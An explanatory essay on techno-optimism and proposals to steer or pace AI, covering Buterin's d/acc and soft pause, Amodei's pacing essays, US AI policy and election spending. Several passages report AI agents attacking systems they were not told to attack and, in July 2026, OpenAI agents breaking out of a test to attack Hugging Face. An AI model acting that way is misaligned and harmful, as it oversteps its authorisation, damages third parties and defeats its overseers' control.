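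Uncertainty is also a reason to look for more evidence before choosing a date. In another of his models, Bostrom supposes that a new system's risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, but developers don't know which. They test the system repeatedly, and more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good results let developers launch about two years sooner, at a slightly higher average risk. The tests are useful only if developers will postpone a launch when a system fails.

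## Techno-optimists who want AI steered or slowed

Some people with very high hopes for technology want to steer AI or slow it down. Two of the best known are Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Buterin wants to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases, but in September 2026 he called for pacing, or limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it.

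### Buterin's exception for AI

Buterin published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. Fortune (2023) describes the 10,000-word essay as a response to the manifesto. Buterin agrees that technology has made life far better and that delaying most inventions does harm. But he thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves special caution, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik's latest blog post elaborates on his views regarding technological optimism* (2023).

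His main reason is that a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors, even in a colony on Mars, whereas most other disasters, including nuclear war, would probably leave some people who could rebuild. He cites a 2022 survey in which AI researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5–10%.

Buterin also worries that even friendly AI might look after people very well but make every important decision for them, as owners do for pets. Optimists who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether to welcome that future, depending on whether they judge progress by health and comfort alone or also value self-government.

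Buterin distrusts a common plan for making AI safe, which is to let a single trusted group build it first. In a series of Twitter polls, he asked people whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a particular company, government or international body have a monopoly on it. In all nine polls, most respondents chose the delay. His followers are not a representative sample, since many people who like Ethereum already distrust central control.

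### What d/acc would speed up

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that help them protect themselves, and to prefer those that don't give a small elite power over everyone else. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), thought Buterin's essay combined many ideas that people often treat as opposites.

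Buterin's political argument starts from geography. Mountains helped the Swiss defend themselves, so small communities could stay free without a powerful protector. On open plains, people were more likely to have to conquer or be conquered. Buterin hopes technology can make the whole world easier to defend, as mountains do. But strong defences can also protect a local tyrant, and he says he wants something closer to Switzerland than to feudal lords in castles, so d/acc has to be democratic as well as defensive.

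Clean indoor air is probably his best example. If each person with a new airborne disease infects 1.5 others, one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If filters and ultraviolet lamps prevent 40% of infections, each person infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. Filters and lamps work whether the disease came from a bat or a laboratory, and they are almost useless to an attacker.

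Buterin's other examples include vaccines, secure software and infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. He also wants tools that help people judge what is true. One is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025), he reports progress on open-source vaccines and on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let someone prove, for example, that she is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth.

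The programme has become quite broad. A one-day d/acc summit in November 2024 also covered longevity and neurotechnology, and ended with a discussion between Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (*d/acc closing panel*, 2024). Longer lives, though welcome, don't protect anyone from an attack. Buterin's interest in neurotechnology fits better, because he hopes connecting brains to computers will help people keep up with AI.

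### Differential technology development

The idea that people should change the order in which technologies arrive is older than d/acc. In 2002 Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development. He wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other dangers. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper, which covers technologies that make another technology safer, defend against it or replace it.

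Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fourteen, and each year without the defence carries a 2% chance of disaster:

| What people change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 14 | 8% |
| Everything goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7 | 4% |
| Only the danger goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 14 | 17% |
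| The defence comes four years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0% |
| The danger comes four years later | Year 14 | Year 14 | 0% |

The second row is the case in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that general acceleration can help. In this case, speeding up the defence reduces the risk as much as delaying the danger does. But anyone can fund an air filter, while delaying a technology usually means stopping somebody from building it. This explains much of d/acc's appeal to people who dislike regulation.

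The scheme depends on being able to tell which technologies are defensive. A program that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help a criminal exploit them. Research on how viruses escape vaccines could lead to better vaccines or more dangerous viruses. Even work on AI safety can speed up AI development. Safety researchers helped develop a method of training models on human judgements of their answers, and companies later used it to turn language models into popular chatbots.

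These examples weaken d/acc without making it useless. Indoor air filters are much more useful for defence than attack, and governments can fund them without deciding whether every other technology is defensive or offensive. For software that finds security flaws, it matters who gets it first, because defenders with a few months' head start can repair the worst flaws. But giving them a head start conflicts with Buterin's preference for openness, since somebody has to decide who counts as a defender and keep the software from everyone else in the meantime.

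It is also hard to build a defence against a danger nobody has seen. People reduced smog and acid rain after living with them for years. With a superintelligent AI they might get only one chance, and air filters and Community Notes would not stop it from doing harm in other ways.

### Liability first, then a "soft pause"

By January 2025, Buterin thought human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence might follow three years after that. He concluded that speeding up good technologies might not be enough and that people might also have to slow down dangerous ones.

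He would start with legal liability. According to Coinlive, he would place it on the people who use an AI system, the companies that provide it and the developers who build it. Each would then have a reason to prevent harm without a regulator specifying how. Liability works less well for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would favour a worldwide "soft pause". ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) says this could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. Manufacturers would build industrial AI chips that stop working unless they receive new digital signatures every week from several international bodies. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's computers and leave their own running. The pause would last a year or two at a critical moment,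 to give people time to prepare.

A longer pause would gradually stop working. If better methods reduced the computing power needed to train a given AI system by two-thirds each year, developers could make up for a 90% cut in computing power in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. Progress on methods would probably slow too, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. The scheme would also need the cooperation of every country that makes advanced chips, and no government has adopted it.

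### Amodei's "compressed" century

Amodei gave one of the most detailed accounts of AI's possible benefits in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagines AI systems more capable than Nobel prize winners in most fields, working many times faster than people, with millions of copies running at once. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compares this to adding a country of 10 million people who are geniuses in every field.

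He expects such systems to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for much of the progress in biology, and that skilled researchers could have made many of them sooner. For example, scientists first noticed the DNA sequences now known as CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but didn't turn them into a gene-editing tool until 2012. If AI systems could do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and telling people or robots how to carry them out, many more of these discoveries might come at once, and the better tools that resulted would make the next ones easier.

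Amodei doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because research needs more than intelligence. Cells and animals take time to grow. Some questions need data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits slow change, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer steps.

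The tenfold speed-up depends on that last expectation. If a new treatment takes ten years, four for thinking and six for experiments and trials, making the thinking a hundred times faster still leaves just over six years. To finish in one year, researchers would have to shorten the experiments and trials drastically too. Amodei points out that trials often take so long because most drugs barely work. A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. But this doesn't help much with prevention. If doctors give healthy 50-year-olds a drug against Alzheimer's disease, they may have to wait twenty years to see whether it worked, unless an earlier measure, such as a blood test, proves reliable.

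Unlike most benefit forecasts, several of his claims about biology are specific enough to check:

| What Amodei expects | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases | Deaths from infection, including in poor countries |
| Cancer cases and deaths fall by 95% or more | National cancer registries |
| Doctors can prevent Alzheimer's disease | The share of people in their eighties who develop it |
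| The human lifespan doubles, to about 150 years | Death rates at every age |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which means between 2031 and 2036. In his 2024 essay, the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

The claim about cancer is very ambitious. Amodei says death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. Achieving it in ten years would require a fall of about 26% a year. A century of progress at the old rate would cut death rates by 87%, so his forecast goes somewhat beyond even the compressed century.

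His argument about lifespan is weaker. He notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and treats another doubling as a continuation of the trend. But much of the first doubling came from preventing deaths in childhood, and in rich countries nearly all children now survive. Like Gordon's running water, that gain can happen only once. A second doubling would require cutting death rates among old people far more than medicine ever has.

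### From racing to pacing

In January 2026, Amodei published a companion essay about the dangers, "The Adolescence of Technology". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wrote that AI systems might be only one or two years from building the next generation on their own (quoted in Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). But he thought it unrealistic to slow the technology much, because if one developer stopped, others would carry on.

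Amodei did want to slow China's AI industry. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (thezvi), criticised Amodei for warning that AI might kill everyone while ruling out most of the costly measures against it.

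Amodei had changed his position by September. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since around the start of summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

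When thousands of people called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own for long, so studying them to learn how to control powerful AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn a lot from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

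This explanation of why delay became more useful is reasonable, but the same argument could always justify waiting for the next model, from which researchers would learn even more. Amodei therefore has to assume that the next few generations will also be much more dangerous to study. The attacks by AI agents are better evidence for that assumption than anything available in 2023.

He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

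- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify what the other does.

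The second step is legally difficult because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei wants the American government to grant an exemption. He thinks a worldwide speed limit on recursive self-improvement is barely possible, and compares it to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles.

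Employees of AI companies have also backed pacing in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei's essay links to. Many such employees own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money too.

Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk's support was more limited. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would prevent some misuse by customers but would not limit what AI agents could do inside the companies. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global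 Times* called the plan an attempt to protect American dominance of AI.

### Could a slower pace bring AI sooner?

The writer Venkatesh Rao instead supports pacing on accelerationist grounds. The tagline of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". It adapts a saying popular among soldiers, that slow is smooth and smooth is fast, meaning that people who rush lose more time to mistakes than they save.

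Whether this is true of AI depends on how much time developers lose to mistakes. A developer who works at full speed but has to stop for four months of the year makes eight months of progress, while one who works steadily at 80% of full speed makes 9.6 months. If accidents stopped the first developer for only one month, rushing would be faster, with 11 months of progress.

Events in 2026 give the slogan some support. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying this had a "real competitive cost". A much worse accident could lead governments to restrict AI for years. Some people think Three Mile Island had this effect on nuclear power, although most of the fall in reactor orders came before it.

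An accelerationist could therefore support pacing without caring about existential risk. But this argument justifies slowing down only when it prevents longer delays later. Unlike someone who supports pacing only for the sake of speed, Amodei would accept a slower arrival if it made AI safer.

### What companies had done by December 2026

The first step has progressed furthest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly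 object to a redaction.

Outside experts had mixed opinions. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Amodei compares his plan to large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners. CNA adds that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and that both had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz praises the commitment but thinks the companies have not fully kept it.

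METR has already used this access to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate supports Amodei's first reason for pacing and comes from outside Anthropic, though Anthropic did invite METR.

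In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that American law require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier development. When he published it on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He calls the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

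The delay is small compared with the speed-up METR found. If Anthropic works twice as fast as it did a year earlier, a year with six weeks lost still brings as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Even this overstates the loss, since the company's smaller research projects continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that outsiders can't check the original date, and that before Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The company's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay, but a major stock index was adding them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

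The proposed speed limit could matter much more. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The effect depends on how long each new model takes to build:

| Time to build a successor | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
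|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 4 |

A wait hardly affects development at a human pace, but it prevents machines from building better machines in rapid succession. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The table is calculated as if all work on the successor stops during the wait. In practice, people and older models could keep working on it, so the true effect would be smaller. Anthropic also exempts safety research, which is sensible, but somebody has to decide what counts as safety research, just as d/acc needs somebody to decide what counts as defensive technology.

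On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

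OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Its advantage is that companies can calculate it before they release a model. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist finds perplexity hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

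By the beginning of December, two companies had made commitments about outside evaluators, but frontier companies had not agreed on any common limit. Congress had not passed the law Amodei wants. The United States and China had agreed to report AI incidents to each other, but that agreement does not limit the pace of development.

### Rivals, incumbents and power

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If they progressed at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by six months. A slowdown that gave him the "extra year or two" he wants could use up the lead. He hopes to avoid this by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft and copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese progress might also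 slow if Chinese developers had fewer new American models to learn from. Otherwise, a long slowdown depends on the third step, which he considers the hardest.

American rivals may not slow down either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic also released new models in November, so releases alone don't show that a company rejects pacing, and endorsing pacing in general terms commits a company to little.

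The same article quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up and thinks large companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. This is Andreessen's complaint about bootleggers, and Anthropic is an obvious suspect because it is one of the leaders. Lawfare points out that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies. A limit on only the most capable models would even help companies that are behind, because they could keep improving while the leaders waited. The danger to competition is greater if lawmakers extend the rules to everyone, or if the leaders use a legal exemption for safety talks to agree on prices.

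Le Pogam also asks who would control the regulators. An agency that can block any new model has great power over the economy, and a government could use that power to favour its friends. Buterin designed his soft pause so that nobody could apply it selectively. Amodei's proposal has no equivalent protection, although published findings from independent evaluators would make a politically motivated decision harder to hide.

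In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the premise that superintelligent AI calls for drastic measures. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control. If they are right, such measures would make things much worse. They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing society to withstand many kinds of harm. Much of d/acc would fit this approach, because cleaner air and more secure software are useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

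A slowdown would also postpone the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes the extra time would greatly reduce the risk, but he gives no figure. The more confident he is about the cures he predicts, the larger that reduction has to be to justify a delay.

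## Techno-optimism in United States AI policy, 2025 and 2026

The federal government had been trying to speed up AI for almost two years when Amodei asked for a law to limit its pace. Officials in Donald Trump's second administration gave three reasons for this policy. They expected AI to do a great deal of good, thought companies would develop it best with few rules, and wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. These arguments don't depend on each other, so someone who dreads AI could accept the one about China.

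### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, presented the policy to other governments at a summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the subject of an earlier summit. He thought AI could start a new industrial revolution on a par with the steam engine, but not if overregulation discouraged people from taking risks. That condition makes the forecast hard to refute, because Vance could blame regulators for any disappointment.

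He was less guarded about work, promising that AI would never replace human beings and saying he expected workers to get higher wages and safer communities. He gave no date for the higher wages, but wages are at least measurable, and so far workers have received only part of the recent gains in productivity.

Vance's belief in free markets is clearest when he discusses regulation. He said small companies face endless legal costs under Europe's data protection law, and that some block European users to avoid them. He also noted that large, established companies often ask for safety rules, and told governments to consider whether such rules would help the public or the companies. Andreessen makes the same complaint about bootleggers. Vance's question is fair, though a rule can help both the public and the companies that ask for it.

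Vance warned against cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment from "authoritarian regimes", though he did not name China. He wanted the government to keep American chips and AI systems away from adversaries, and to make sure that companies built the most powerful systems in the United States with American chips. A strict believer in free markets would leave those decisions to buyers and sellers.

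The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* describes the speech as a vision of permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try new technologies without prior approval. In the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) instead emphasises a widening international rift. About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

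### The January order and the Action Plan

On his first day in office, Trump revoked a 2023 order by President Biden that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave officials 180 days to write a plan and told them to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American leadership.

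In the new order, Trump credits the country's position in AI to its free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. He sets a goal of "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He gives no reason to think that dominance will make people flourish, so the order's optimism about technology is only an assumption. The mention of research institutions also fits badly with his budget proposal that spring, which would have cut the National Science Foundation's funding by more than half, though Congress kept most of the money.

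The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan repeats the same three aims and presents them as the prize for winning a race. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Ford (2025) reads it mainly as a plan to beat China, and the officials who introduced it gave the same impression. In a statement released with the plan (White House, 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, put more emphasis on workers and on avoiding "Orwellian" uses.

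The plan combines acceleration with safety measures. It proposes cutting red tape and opening federal land to data centres, but it also recommends research on how AI systems reach their answers, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. Buterin would probably count the DNA checks as defensive technology.

The plan also compares AI to the space race, which had an endpoint that both sides recognised. Nobody has defined what would count as winning the AI race, so there is no way to tell when the country could safely slow down.

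A rough calculation shows what the argument about China assumes. Let *V* be how much better it is for the United States to lead in AI than for China to, and *L* the loss from a disaster that would hurt everyone. Suppose racing raises America's chance of leading by 30 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 5. Racing is worthwhile if

0.30 × *V* > 0.05 × *L*,

or if the disaster would be less than six times as bad as losing the lead. If China responds by speeding up just as much, America's chance of leading may not improve at all, and the extra risk remains. People who expect China to race in any case will think this response matters little, while those who think China is reacting to the United States will think it matters a great deal.

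The administration did not always put competition with China or free markets first. In August 2025, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful AI chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

### The attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most American AI rules come from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these rules for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed it.

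In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a team of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law himself, so the order's effect depends on how judges rule and how much states need the money.

The December order rests mostly on competition with China and on the cost of following many different rules. The cost argument is strongest for small companies. If complying with each of ten state laws cost $200,000, the $2 million total would be 40% of revenue for a start-up that earns $5 million a year, but only 0.04% for a company that earns $5 billion. This is a good objection to broad laws such as Colorado's 2024 law on the use of AI in hiring and lending. It is weaker against California's law of September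 2025, which reserves its heaviest requirements for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Those larger developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, while all frontier developers must report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

Someone who trusts markets because they allow many experiments also has a reason to let states experiment with different rules. If Colorado's law works badly, other states can avoid copying it. Opponents of state laws usually reply that developers can't easily make a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for everyone. That supports a single national rule, but Congress could make it strict or lenient. Removing the state laws without replacing them requires the further belief that companies will do better without rules.

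### Nuclear power as a warning

Supporters of light regulation often cite nuclear power to show that caution can do harm. Andreessen did so in his manifesto, and in May 2025 Trump made the same argument about nuclear regulation itself. He complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to protect people from remote risks without considering the harm its caution caused. He ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050.

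The argument is strong because the alternative to nuclear power was often coal. Our World in Data, using European estimates, puts deaths from coal at about 25 per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and deaths from nuclear power at 0.03. A 1 GW reactor that runs 90% of the time generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing a coal plant with one could prevent nearly 200 deaths a year, or fewer if the coal plant had modern filters.

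One reply is that regulation only partly explains what happened, since French reactors also became more expensive and American utilities cancelled many orders before the accident at Three Mile Island. Another is that AI currently faces lighter rules than nuclear power. Building a reactor in the United States requires a licence, but training an AI model doesn't, and California and New York mostly require disclosure from AI developers. The warning is a forecast that mild rules will grow into strict ones. That has happened in some industries, but American regulators relaxed their control of airline fares and routes in the late 1970s.

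Accidents have also held nuclear power back a great deal. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany shut eight reactors within months and closed its last remaining ones in 2023. Rules that prevent accidents can therefore protect an industry's future as well as the public. Nuclear power is also a poor example of what free markets can do on their own. In 1957 Congress limited how much companies would have to pay after a major accident, because private insurers would not cover the full risk.

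The most important difference is that even the worst reactor accident would have left most of humanity unharmed, and people disagree about whether the same is true of AI.

### Did the policies speed up AI?

Vance credited America's lead in AI to its open regulatory environment. He may be right, but the country also has the world's largest capital markets, the leading chip designers and many of the best universities. China, with a much more controlling government, came second. Comparing countries doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

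Comparing the years before and after January 2025 is just as hard. Investment in AI was already growing fast, and Trump had few federal rules to remove. The largest effect of his policies may have been to discourage new rules, an effect nobody can observe. Some of the clearest slowdowns of 2026 also came from the companies. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because of what its own agents had done. A critic could argue that mandatory testing would have prevented the incidents and the pauses that followed, and an accelerationist could argue that a regulator would have imposed longer pauses, but the events don't settle the disagreement.

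Policies on infrastructure are easier to test. Officials could publish how many months data centres wait for permits and grid connections, and compare places that changed their rules with places that did not. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters passed 46 of 47 local measures to limit data centres in November 2026. Researchers therefore have almost no opportunity for another test, comparing communities that narrowly accepted limits with those that narrowly rejected them.

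Even a policy that clearly made AI arrive sooner would confirm only a forecast about when AI would arrive. To show that acceleration works in the sense Vance meant, its supporters would also have to show that wages or health had improved, and that people would not have had these gains if AI had developed more slowly.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the election committees

The investors who argued for acceleration in 2023 were well organised by 2025. In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz published a "Little Tech Agenda", in which they called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to support politicians of either party who agreed with them. Vance used the phrase "little tech" in Paris, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI. The firm wants Congress to set one national standard and to punish harmful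 uses of AI instead of regulating how developers build it.

A law on harmful uses of AI works when harm begins with a user, such as a criminal who uses a chatbot for fraud, but less well when it begins with the developer. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was using the agents, so such a law would have had to treat OpenAI's own test as the use.

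In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The super PAC has separate affiliates that support Democrats and Republicans. One of the super PAC's leaders says in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* that it wants candidates who understand the need for a national framework, which in practice means overriding at least some state laws.

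Its main opponent was Public First, which wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that half of the money raised by one of its groups had come from Anthropic. The election results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which appeared with two races undecided:

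| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million in 2025 | $80 million by the summer of 2026 |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the percentages do not show that it had more influence. Suppose that, without the committee's spending, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 40% chance. About 41 of them would still have won.

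It did badly in the closer contests. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes its best-known defeat, in the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. The Republicans it backed in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* adds that Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million donation in September.

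Leading the Future had its clearest success in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million to help him. But Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote the AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in Congress with Public First's support.

Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. It also notes strong national feeling against Republicans, so AI probably explains only part of the result. Both AI networks had mostly stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis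 of official records by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS.

NDTV Profit notes that both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. Neither would have appealed much to voters who wanted less AI.

### What the public and the experts think

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

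| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over that time | 23% | 73% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited about it | 51% | 15% |
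| More worried that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

The gap is far too large to be sampling error. Experts know more about what AI can do, but many of them also earn their living from it, and neither fact shows who is right about its effect on everyone else. The two groups hardly differ on regulation. More than half of these unusually optimistic experts feared that the government would do too little to regulate AI, which is evidence against the idea that people want rules only because they don't understand the technology.

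Pew repeated the question about excitement and concern in June 2025 with 5,023 adults. Half were more concerned than excited about AI, 10% were more excited, and 38% were equally concerned and excited. Quoting only the first two figures makes the public sound more hostile than it is.

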